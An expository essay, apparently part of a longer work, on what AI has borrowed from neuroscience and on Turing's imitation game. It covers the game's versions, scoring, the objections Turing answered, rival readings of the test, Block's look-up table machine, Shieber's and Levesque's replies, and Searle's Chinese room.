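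*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) criticizes the habit of removing one part at a time. The researchers evolved a very small network that averaged 337 points at *Space Invaders*, compared with 148 for random play. Removing one particular neuron made almost no difference, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. When they removed parts in many combinations and averaged the effect of each part, the same neuron turned out to be the most important. This method is much better than single removals at finding which parts matter, but it doesn't explain how the network plays.

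### What AI owes to neuroscience

AI researchers may have benefited from studying the brain even without copying it. The Transmitter credits neuroscience with several AI methods, including storing information in connection strengths, convolutional networks and reinforcement learning. The psychologist Samuel Gershman (2024) examined some of these claims in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* and concluded that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas had mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

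The artificial neuron is the clearest example of what AI has taken from the brain. McCulloch and Pitts based theirs on real neurons, and their paper was the only one that von Neumann cited in his 1945 design for a stored-program computer. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described a network that learned to recognise patterns by changing the strengths of its connections. Language models still store what they learn in connection strengths. Gershman mentioned this work but examined two other examples, convolution and reinforcement learning, so his review does not show that AI gained little from copying the neuron.

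A convolutional network applies the same feature detector at every position in a picture. A detector that covers 5 by 5 pixels needs 25 weights, so a network with a separate detector for each of 10,000 positions would have to learn 250,000 weights, while a convolutional network reuses the same 25. Kunihiko Fukushima built an early version in 1980, drawing on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery of cells in the visual cortex that respond to light in one small area. But those cells were not copies of one another, and the areas they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Gershman points out that sharing the weights contradicted the biology but made the method practical. A more faithful copy of the visual cortex would therefore have been less useful.

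In reinforcement learning a program learns from rewards. One important method keeps an estimate *V* of the reward that will follow from each situation, and after each step corrects the earlier estimate:

new *V*(before) = *V*(before) + *α* × [reward + *V*(after) − *V*(before)]

The number *α* sets the size of the correction. If a program rates its position in a game at 0.5, makes a move that earns no immediate reward, and rates the next position at 0.7, then with *α* = 0.1 it raises the first estimate to 0.52.

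Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this approach while they were also modelling how animals learn. Gershman compares a paper they wrote in 1981 with a chapter from 1990. Both relied on largely the same animal experiments, but only the chapter used the new method, which Sutton had worked out in the meantime by clarifying the problem. Gershman argues that if the experiments had been a powerful source of inspiration, the method should have appeared by 1981. This argument is not very strong, because an idea can come from an experiment and still take years to develop. His claim that biology had little to do with the method is stronger, because the animal experiments belonged to psychology and the research linking the method to dopamine in the brain came later.

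In 2017, Hassabis and colleagues also credited neuroscience with a technique used in DeepMind's program for playing Atari games. The program stored its experiences and learned from them again later, which they traced to theories about the hippocampus, a brain region that replays recent activity during rest and sleep. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had described the technique in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats. The method did not depend on neuroscience, although DeepMind's researchers may well have taken encouragement from it.

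The case for attention is weaker. Attention lets a language model weigh how much each word matters to the others. Murray recounts in *The promise of NeuroAI* that neuroscientists proposed a related mechanism in 1998 to explain why some things in a scene stand out. Computer scientists working on translation developed attention independently in 2014, because their networks had to squeeze a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and did badly on long ones. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which kept attention and dropped the recurrent connections that earlier networks shared with the brain. The Transmitter adds that the calculation would be awkward to carry out with neurons and has little to do with what neuroscientists call attention.

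Neuroscientists have since looked for attention in the brain. Murray reports that in 2021 MIT researchers found that transformers predicted brain activity during language tasks far better than other models did. There is still no conclusive evidence, however, that the brain uses attention as transformers do. Like Hassabis, Gershman thinks it counts in an algorithm's favour if neuroscientists find it in the brain, but he considers neuroscience more useful for checking algorithms this way than as a source of ideas.

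### Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, believed for decades that making them more like the brain would make them better. As late as December 2022, he proposed a new training method because he doubted the brain could use backpropagation, the standard way to calculate which direction to adjust each weight. When he left Google in the spring of 2023, he said he had changed his mind and now thought backpropagation might be a better way of learning than the brain's.

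One of his reasons was that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, though it had far fewer connections than a brain. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he estimated that the largest language models had at most one trillion. He was also impressed that many copies of a digital model can be trained on different data and then combine what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so they have to pass on knowledge slowly through language.

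The comparison of sizes shows that a model can store a lot in few connections, but the model is also trained on thousands of times more words than a person hears in a lifetime. Hinton replied that a trained model can learn a new task from a handful of examples, and that the fair comparison is with an adult, who has also spent years learning. That is a reasonable answer about new tasks, but a child still learns to speak from far less language than a model needs.

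## Turing's imitation game and what it was meant to settle

Hinton compared language models with people partly by counting the connections inside each. Turing wanted to compare machines and people without looking inside either.

### Why he would not define his terms

Turing began his 1950 paper by granting that a discussion of whether machines can think ought to start with definitions of "machine" and "think", but he declined to give them. He argued that if the definitions followed normal usage, a Gallup poll could answer the question, which he thought absurd. He was surely right, because a poll in 1950 would have recorded what people were used to saying about the machines they knew, which is poor evidence about a machine nobody had yet built.

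The argument rules out only definitions taken from common usage. It leaves open a scientific definition, which might come from a theory of the kind Furber asks for, and a definition that an author lays down. Turing himself laid one down for "machine". He wanted to allow every engineering technique but exclude "men born in the usual manner". He considered requiring that the engineers all be of one sex, but saw that somebody might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, which he did not want to count as building a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers to the game.

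Turing did not define "think", and he called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He was predicting what a Gallup poll would find, and did not offer this as an answer to the question.

### The game and its versions

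The first version of the game has three human players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions them and then has to say which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong answer. If asked about the length of his hair, he might claim that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the real woman, but the man can type the same thing.

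Turing then asked whether interrogators would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part as they do with a man and a woman. On a literal reading, the machine now has to pass for a woman, and some commentators have taken this to be the real test. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, thinks this unlikely, because a man plays B later in the paper and in 1952 Turing described the machine as pretending to be a man. He thinks the game between the man and woman is there to set the score the machine has to match. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges called that game a red herring.

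Gonçalves offers a historical explanation for why Turing's game has a man imitate a woman. Jefferson's 1949 lecture discussed the mechanical tortoises built by the neurophysiologist Grey Walter. Jefferson expected a real tortoise to find one "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate", because sex hormones affect how animals behave. Turing may have been mocking this idea by making the man compete with a real woman. The explanation is plausible but circumstantial, since it rests on the timing and the fact that Turing had read the lecture.

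Turing changed the replacement question again later in the paper. He expected readers to ask why he did not try the experiment at once on existing computers, and answered that he was asking whether there are *imaginable* digital computers that would do well. He then used universality to simplify the question. If any discrete-state machine could play the game well, a digital computer could too, by mimicking it. So he needed to consider only one computer, and ask whether it could play A satisfactorily, with a man as B, if it had more storage, more speed and a suitable program.

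This makes the question clearer but also harder to answer "no", because a better program might still exist no matter how many have failed.

Turing had described a simpler game in his 1948 report. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) examine it closely in *Turing's First Imitation Game*. The game uses a "paper machine", a set of written rules for playing chess that a person carries out by hand. One rather poor player, C, sits in a separate room and plays against either another poor player or the person working the rules. Turing wrote that C might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent it was, and that he had done a less ideal form of the experiment.

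Temtsin and Bartneck ask why the human opponent had to be poor at chess. They cite studies in which weaker players rely more on searching through possible moves and stronger players more on recognising positions. A weak player therefore works more like the machine, and they conclude that the game can also show when people behave like machines. A simpler explanation is that the paper machine played a "not very bad" game, so a strong human player would have been easy to tell from it.

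The last version comes from *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion in which Newman and Jefferson also took part. Here a jury questions one hidden witness at a time. The jurors should not be experts on machines, and the machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of them. Each jury judges many times, and sometimes the witness really is a man, so jurors can't simply answer "machine" every time. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the jury can ask anything, and its questions don't have to be real questions "any more than questions in a law court".

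| Version | Witnesses | What counts as doing well |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | A paper chess machine or a poor human player, one at a time | The opponent finds it hard to tell which it is |
| 1950, first question | A machine and a woman | Interrogators go wrong as often as with a man and a woman |
| 1950, later question | A digital computer and a man | The computer plays its part "satisfactorily" |
| 1950, forecast | A digital computer and an unspecified human | Interrogators are right at most 70 percent of the time after five minutes |
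| 1952 | A machine or a man, one at a time | The machine takes in a considerable proportion of the jury |

### How to score it

The two numerical rules in the 1950 paper can give different results. Suppose that interrogators correctly pick out the man in 60 percent of games between a man and a woman. A machine that they identify correctly in 65 percent of games meets the forecast but fails the first rule, because they are wrong in only 35 percent of its games, compared with 40 percent for the man and woman. If they instead pick out the man in 80 percent of games, a machine that they identify correctly in 75 percent passes the first rule but does not meet the forecast. To apply the first rule, someone has to run the game with men and women as well.

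In 1950 Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast, though people often treat the 70 percent as a pass mark. Random guessing is right half the time, so an interrogator could still do better than chance against a machine that only just met the forecast. In 1952 he thought a machine would need at least 100 years to have any chance if all questions were allowed. IEEE Spectrum uses this to dismiss as a myth the claim that he expected a machine to pass around the year 2000. The two forecasts are compatible, since five minutes with an average interrogator is a much easier trial than unlimited questioning.

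Turing never said how many interrogators a trial would need. An interrogator who is right 70 percent of the time in the long run could easily be right anywhere from 10 to 18 times in 20 games, so a small trial can't show whether a machine has met his forecast.

The number of witnesses also matters. In the 1950 game exactly one of the two witnesses is the machine, so an interrogator who finds both convincing still has to choose between them. In the 1952 version jurors judge one witness at a time and can call every witness human. The games with a real man expose jurors who always say "machine", but detecting jurors who always say "human" requires comparing how often the jury calls the machine human with how often it calls the man human.

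### What the typed channel leaves out

The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the witnesses, and receives their answers by teleprinter or through a go-between. This was partly to stop tone of voice from revealing which witness was which. Turing also wanted to draw "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". Even if chemists could make perfect artificial skin, he saw little point in covering a thinking machine with it. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. In the broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), he hoped that nobody would make great efforts to give machines a human shape, and compared the likely results to artificial flowers.

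Typed answers can still reveal some physical differences, such as speed. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. A machine that answered correctly and at once would reveal that it was a machine, and Turing expected one programmed for the game to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

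This choice of channel partly defines thinking, because it assumes that whatever matters about thinking can show up in typed answers. Someone who counts finding the way out of a burning building as intelligence would want a different test. Turing seems to have known this. He told BBC listeners in 1952 that the important thing was to separate the properties of a brain they wanted to discuss from those they did not, and gave the example that nobody cares that a brain has the consistency of cold porridge. Engineers who borrow from the brain have to decide which of its parts and processes matter, but Turing only had to decide which behaviour matters, so builders could put whatever they liked inside the machine.

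### The nine objections

The longest part of the paper answers people who think that machines cannot think.

| Objection | Turing's reply, in brief |
|---|---|
| Theological: only beings with immortal souls think | An almighty God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine |
| Heads in the sand: thinking machines would be too dreadful | People who feel this need consolation more than an argument |
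| Mathematical: for any given machine, there are questions it cannot answer correctly | Nobody has proved that human minds are free of such limits |
| Consciousness: behaviour without feeling is not thought | We do not demand proof of feeling from other people |
| Various disabilities: no machine will ever enjoy strawberries and cream, fall in love or make mistakes | People generalise from the few simple machines they have met |
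| Lady Lovelace's: a machine can do only what we know how to order | Machines often surprise the people who program them, and some could learn |
| Continuity: the nervous system does not move in discrete steps | An interrogator could not exploit the difference |
| Informality: no set of rules covers everything a person does | A person may still obey laws of nature, as a machine does |
| Extra-sensory perception: a human witness might read the interrogator's mind | Put the witnesses in a "telepathy-proof room" |

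Turing called the last objection on his list quite a strong one. He thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, which hardly any scientist would say now. He imagined a telepathic man guessing the suits of 400 cards and getting 130 right, while a computer guessing at random gets about 100, a difference large enough to identify the machine.

Gonçalves points out that Turing discussed the objections through the game, which put people and machines on the same footing. This works well when a critic says a machine will lack some ability, because one can then ask how the lack would show up in its answers. It works less well for the theological objection. Turing remarked that people who held that objection, or the second on his list, would probably not be interested in any criterion.

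### Why the machine need not be built like a brain

The objection from continuity bears most directly on copying the brain. A digital computer moves from one definite state to another, but a neuron does not, and a small change in the size of an incoming impulse can greatly change the impulse it sends on. Jefferson had argued along similar lines that nerve impulses depend on chemistry as well as electricity. If tiny differences matter and a digital machine has to round them off, its behaviour will sooner or later depart from the brain's.

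Turing accepted that the two kinds of machine are different, but denied that an interrogator could take advantage of it. He chose a simpler continuous machine to make the point, the differential analyser, which did calculations by physical movements that vary smoothly. Some models typed out their results, so they could take part in the game. A differential analyser is slightly inaccurate, and its errors vary from one run to the next. A digital computer could not predict exactly what a particular analyser would answer on a particular occasion. But if the interrogator asked for the value of π, which is about 3.1416, the computer could choose its answer at random with suitable weights:

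| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

If the computer printed 3.1416 every time, an interrogator could identify it by its accuracy. With these weights, its answers average 3.1406 and vary as the analyser's might. An interrogator who asked 100 times would expect roughly 55 answers of 3.14 and 5 of 3.12 from either machine. The computer doesn't need true randomness, because, as Turing noted elsewhere in the paper, a machine could make its choices depend on the digits of π, and an observer could not normally tell these choices from random ones.

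A computer can stand in for a continuous machine without reproducing its exact behaviour, as long as it gives answers the continuous machine might have given. In a letter of about June 1951 to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves published, Turing applied the same idea to neurons. If people can describe neurons' behaviour in terms of probabilities, a large and fast enough computer can calculate "random samples" of how a brain would behave. Turing wrote that the result would be "another species of the thinking genus" rather than a man. He also wrote that the simulation might need more storage than anyone would ever have, and that even with enough storage, people might fail to find the program.

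The example works because somebody already knows how the analyser's errors are distributed, and π is a single number. In a conversation, each answer depends on everything said before, and nobody can write out the probabilities in a table. Turing's reply therefore removes one reason to think the task is impossible, but it does not show how to do it. It also assumes that fooling the interrogator is what matters. Someone who thinks that thought itself requires continuous chemistry can accept the π example and still disagree.

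But it does weaken the case for copying a brain in every detail. The same brain, started twice from almost the same state, might produce different sentences, so a successful emulation would not have to say exactly what the original would have said. The simulated flies in the previous section already depend on digital computers that approximate continuous voltages.

### Definition, criterion or evidence

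Turing's readers have long disagreed about how he thought success in the game was related to thinking. French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, called the test "a simple operational definition of intelligence". Hodges and the philosopher Ned Block have also described it as a definition. The evidence is that Turing replaced the original question and called it meaningless. If thinking simply *is* doing well in the game, Turing can say that once we agree a machine plays perfectly, there is no further question about whether it thinks.

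Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, objected that that answer makes a measuring instrument infallible by definition, the fault that people found in Bridgman's account of length. It becomes absurd to ask whether a machine that passed had fooled careless interrogators, or whether one that failed could still think. Carnap's reduction sentences would not help much, because they would leave machines that never took the test unclassified but still make the test infallible for those that did.

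There is also strong evidence that Turing didn't intend the game as a definition of thinking. He wrote that he would replace the question of whether machines can think "instead of attempting such a definition", and he called the game a criterion. In the 1952 broadcast he said "I don't want to give a definition of thinking", and some listeners complained to the BBC that the speakers had avoided giving one. He also suggested that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a man does. Such a machine could fail the game, so he can't have thought that passing was part of what "thinking" means.

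Copeland concludes that success in the imitation game is arguably a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one. In his comparison, anyone who breathes without help is alive, but so is a patient on a ventilator. This reading answers the complaint that the game is unfair to machines that think in their own way, because failing it does not show that a machine cannot think.

Copeland's reading also gives Turing a reply to the look-up table machine, an imagined machine that answers by finding a stored reply to each possible conversation so far. Such a machine would refute a definition of thinking as passing the test, because a definition has to hold in every imaginable case. Copeland thinks Turing claimed only that any machine that passes in the actual world thinks, and nobody could build or search a table of that size. But even one real program that passed by a trick, without thinking,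 would refute that claim.

Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the turing test*, argued more modestly that passing the game is good inductive evidence that a machine thinks, much as a fever is evidence of an infection. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes his condition that the test be rigorous. In 2001 Moor again defended the game as an inductive test and rejected the operational reading. Because evidence can mislead, neither an imaginary table nor a real trick refutes him. A long interrogation by skilful people is also stronger evidence than five minutes with a casual questioner.

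Moor needs a reason to treat conversation as good evidence of understanding in a machine. Good conversation goes with understanding in people, but psychologists' tests of people may not carry over to machines, and the same could be true of the game. Turing did treat the game as a source of evidence when he compared it to the oral examinations that teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". Nobody thinks that understanding means passing an oral examination. In 1952 he suggested calling machines that passed the game "Grade A" machines, to avoid begging the question of whether they think. He said that asking whether machines could pass was not the same as asking whether they think, but near enough for the discussion. These remarks fit Moor's reading better than Copeland's, though Turing never wrote of inductive evidence.

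### The observer's share

In her IEEE Spectrum article, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot begins by asking why Turing scores the interrogator's mistakes if the game measures the machine's behaviour. Her answer comes from the last section of Turing's 1948 report, "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing wrote there that our judgement of whether something is intelligent depends as much on our "own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One person may find a machine intelligent, while another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, does not.

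Proudfoot takes this to mean that intelligence resembles colour. On one common view, a tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight, so the concept of red refers to observers. In the same way, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game in the actual world. Like Copeland, she treats this as only a sufficient condition. Her reading explains why Turing wanted interrogators who were not experts on machines, and why he thought he could replace the question of whether machines can think with one about what interrogators decide. It also answers the objection that the game tests people's judgment instead of the machine, since on this reading their judgment is part of what makes something intelligent.

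This reading requires Turing to say who the average interrogator is, and the average interrogator may change over time. Someone who has talked to chatbots for years notices patterns that a listener in 1952 would have missed. The same program could then be intelligent in one decade and not in the next, unless the standard is tied to a date or a level of experience, which Turing did not do. The textual evidence is also indirect, since he did not repeat the phrase "emotional concept" in the 1950 paper. Gonçalves reads the 1948 passage as a point about bias. In his view, experts who can explain a machine's behaviour are quick to deny that it is intelligent, so ordinary people, who lack this habit, make better judges.

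### A thought experiment for critics

In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves reads the imitation game as a series of variations rather than a single experiment, and compares them with the method physicist Ernst Mach described for thought experiments. Mach imagined a stone falling from greater and greater heights, until the reader saw no reason why the Moon should not be falling too. Turing similarly changed the witnesses from a man and a woman to a machine and a woman, then two machines, then a machine and a man. At each step, the reader has to say why imitation should suddenly become impossible.

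This explains why the paper is so vague about procedure. Turing spent just over three pages on the proposal, six on computers and more than eighteen on objections and learning machines. On this view, when Hayes and Ford criticised the game's design in 1995, they were judging an illustration as if it were a laboratory protocol. Gonçalves also cites Karl Popper's rule that the idealisations in an imaginary experiment should be concessions to the opponent, and treats the demands for conversation and for imitating a woman as such concessions.

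But Turing cared how real trials came out, and he would have had little reason to if that was all he wanted. He said he had tried the 1948 chess game. In 1950 he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and that the only satisfactory support for his beliefs would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes this phrase to mean building a machine that learns, but Turing had just given a storage capacity, a time limit and a percentage, which is more detail than an illustration needs.

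Gonçalves also argues that a machine qualifies for the game only if nobody built it specifically to pass, so the chatbots in later contests never took Turing's test. In a 1951 lecture, Turing did call it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that they produced a structure its teacher had planned, but he was talking about education. In the 1950 paper he wrote about preparing a machine for the game and programming it to make misleading mistakes, and in 1952 he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" to make it seem more like a man. By those remarks, a builder can enter a machine designed to deceive, and the interrogator has to detect it.

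## The objection that behaviour does not show how an answer was produced

An interrogator sees a witness's answers but not how the witness arrived at them. Two students may give the same correct answer even if one worked it out and the other copied it. Critics of the imitation game have argued that a machine could likewise produce all the right answers by the wrong process, though they disagree about what the right process would be.

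### Feelings and the oral examination

In 1949, Jefferson required a machine not only to write a sonnet but also to "know that it had written it", and to feel pleasure at its successes and grief when its valves fused. Artificially signalling these feelings, which he called "an easy contrivance", would not be enough. Turing quoted the passage and took it as a denial that his test was valid.

Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of the argument from consciousness, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. The same standard applies to other people, so two people could each go on believing that only they think. To avoid arguing about this continually, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected that most people who used the argument would give it up once they saw that it left them unable to be sure that anyone else thinks.

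He then imagined an oral examination of the sonnet-writing machine. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the sonnet's first line, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A machine that played a recording of someone reading a sonnet would be an easy contrivance, but Turing doubted that Jefferson would say the same of one that could keep up answers like these.

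The answers are good evidence that the witness understands the line. But Jefferson had asked about feeling, and a witness could explain why a line scans without feeling anything. Someone can doubt that a machine has feelings without doubting that other people do. People have the same sort of brain and body, and each person knows from experience that such a brain can have feelings. A digital computer doesn't have that sort of brain or body, so the polite convention doesn't obviously extend to it. Turing accepted that there is a mystery about consciousness, but thought that people need not solve it to find out whether a machine can do well in the game. That is true, but it doesn't answer Jefferson's question. The examination is an even weaker test of feeling in a large language model, because its training text contains many descriptions of grief and joy, and it would probably talk convincingly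 about them whether or not it felt anything.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Turing complained that people are seldom impressed by a machine's ability once they hear how it works, because any mechanical method seems to them "really rather base". They seem to be right about at least one imaginary machine, the look-up table machine. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described such a machine in 1956 and called its table a "dictionary". Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper quotes the passage.

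In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block developed this into a full argument. He first revised the behavioural view of intelligence to avoid some easier objections. Human judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so he dropped the judge and supposed that somebody could define a sensible reply. An intelligent person may be paralysed or pretending to be stupid, so he required only the capacity to reply sensibly. On the revised view, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say.

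Then he described a machine that has this capacity. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies consistent, they might give the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, and the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B, C. Block's argument runs:

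1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, then any machine with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The look-up table machine would have that capacity, for conversations of up to an hour.
3. The look-up table machine is not intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not that capacity, and whether a reply is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produced it.

Block called this last claim psychologism. In support of premise 3, he wrote that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation. Block also answered the objection that any program's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. He argued that if engineers gave a machine the means to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, as a child's is, whatever the parents contributed. He compared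 the table to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who looks like a genius until people find out what he is doing.

Block did not require a machine to work as people do. He thought Martians with quite different mental machinery could be intelligent, so his argument does not support copying the brain. It excludes one way of producing replies, looking them up in a table, and Block admitted that he could say little about the "richness" this method lacks. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. But a question about this morning's news, for instance, would not necessarily expose the table. Block had pointed out that the programmers could choose to imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years.

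### How large the table would be

English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which means that the number of plausible texts roughly doubles with each extra character. A conversation of 1,500 characters is about 300 words, or a minute and a half of speech. The number of plausible conversations of that length is about

2<sup>1500</sup> ≈ 10<sup>451</sup>.

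The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10<sup>371</sup> conversations. Block also described a version that saves space by storing only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator types half of the characters, the table would still need 2<sup>750</sup> replies, which is more than 10<sup>225</sup>.

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) uses this kind of arithmetic to defend the test. Shieber agrees with Block that the table is conceivable, but argues that a judge can establish by conversation alone that a particular machine isn't using one. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Suppose someone claims to know that two large networks differ in structure. A sceptic secretly picks one, scrambles the labels on its points, and asks the claimant which network it was.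 If the networks have the same structure, the scrambled copy fits both and the claimant can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. By repeating the test, the sceptic can make the chance of error as small as necessary, though the result is never a proof in the strict sense.

Shieber treated a Turing test as a sample of this sort. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. The chance that it will do so in more than three quarters of *k* randomly chosen conversations is less than e<sup>−*k*/16</sup>, which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000. A good enough score therefore shows that the machine could also handle a large share of the conversations that nobody tried. If it relied on a table, the table would have to contain replies for those too.

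In the supplement to *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber calculated how long a conversation such a table could support, if people speak 200 words a minute:

| Storage available to the machine | Longest conversation (seconds) |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, with one bit in each of the smallest volumes physics recognises | 37 |
| The same, but signals from the store must arrive in time for the reply | 27 |
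| The same, using the stricter limit that physicists derive from a region's surface area | 18 |
| A sphere one mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 |

A machine that does well for longer than this must have compressed the possible conversations into some more general method, far smaller than a table of replies. Shieber argued that Block's example gives no reason to doubt that such a machine is intelligent, though he did not claim that the compression proves it is.

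The calculation assumes the judge samples evenly from everything anyone could say. Real interrogators ask about the weather and people's childhoods much more often than most things, so a machine could store replies to common remarks and use tricks for the rest. Block suggested a hybrid like this. Shieber's argument doesn't rule out such a machine, though an interrogator who asks unusual questions can make it much less likely. Shieber also pointed out that the proof convinces only the person who asks the questions. Someone who reads a transcript afterwards can't tell whether the judge chose the questions freely or kept to subjects the programmers had prepared.

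### Twenty numbers to add

In his 2009 paper *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Levesque replaced conversation with a much simpler task. A person who can't add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A contains every answer. The first number on the list gives the chapter, the second the section, and so on through twenty levels to the sum, which the person copies out, giving the correct answer without adding. But Book A needs 10<sup>200</sup> entries. Even if the universe had 10<sup>100</sup> atoms, the generous figure Levesque used, each atom would have to hold 10<sup>100</sup> sums. A book with 10<sup>20</sup> entries, about the most he thought anyone could store at the time, would have a 1 in 10<sup>180</sup> chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

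Book B is a pamphlet with a table of the sums of all pairs of single digits, and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. People who memorise it may not realise that the marks stand for numbers, but Levesque thought they would really be adding. Book B also contains a table, so the use of a table can't be what is wrong with Book A. Someone with a better memory could use a table for pairs of two-digit numbers and take two columns at a time. The difference is that people can extend Book B to longer lists with a small change, whereas Book A is useless for any list it doesn't contain.

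Levesque conceded that a large enough table could fake addition if each sum involved only two ten-digit numbers. With twenty numbers, he argued, the only practical way to get the answers right is to do something that deserves to be called addition. He thought conversation was even harder to fake, and concluded that Turing was right to concentrate on behaviour. This conclusion is less secure than his point about addition, because a list of numbers has one correct sum, while many replies will do in a conversation. If the interrogator overlooks vague answers, a partial fake can pass more easily than it would in an arithmetic test.

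### Whether an impossible machine matters

Copeland holds that Turing's criterion has to work only in the actual world, and cites an exchange from the 1952 broadcast in support. Newman said it would take only an hour or two to write a routine that made the Manchester computer analyse every variation in chess, if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years for the result. Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty lay in this "time factor". He was evidently thinking of machines that could answer in a reasonable time.

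Block had anticipated the complaint that his machine was too big. He roughly estimated that an hour's conversation could go 10<sup>1500</sup> ways, and accepted that this was more than the number of particles in the universe. He suggested that physics might still permit the table if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, but Shieber replied that the surface-area limit holds no matter how finely matter divides. Block's main argument doesn't depend on that suggestion, because it attacks a claim about what intelligence *is* and so requires only that the machine be conceivable.

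Block also considered changing the definition to require that the machine avoid an explosion of storage or search. This requirement concerns how the machine works inside, so Block was right that anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. Shieber accepted such a requirement, but he also showed that an interrogator can test whether a machine meets it without opening the machine. Even if the internal process is what makes a reply intelligent, the replies may still be good evidence of that process.

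### The Chinese room

The philosopher Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, made a broader objection that applies to every program, not just one that looks up replies. He had in mind the programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Most people asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they held a stored outline of what happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

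Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching some of the shapes with others. The people outside pass in more Chinese, and he follows the rules and passes shapes back. Without his knowledge, they call what they pass in "questions" and what he returns "answers". In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. The argument is short:

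1. A computer program consists of rules for handling symbols by their shape alone.
2. A person could follow any such rules for Chinese without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* summarises Searle's position as the claims that syntax, the arrangement of symbols, is not enough for meaning and that brains cause minds. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he counted people as machines. He concluded that anything able to understand must share the brain's power to cause understanding, and left it to experiment to determine whether materials other than living tissue have that power.

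Many AI researchers replied that even if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system made up of the man, the rules and the paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer assumes that the man would know about any understanding that took place in him. Levesque denied that assumption, since someone who has memorised Book B can add without knowing that he is adding. The comparison is limited, because adding may be just a matter of following a good general procedure, while understanding the word "hamburger" seems to require some connection with hamburgers.

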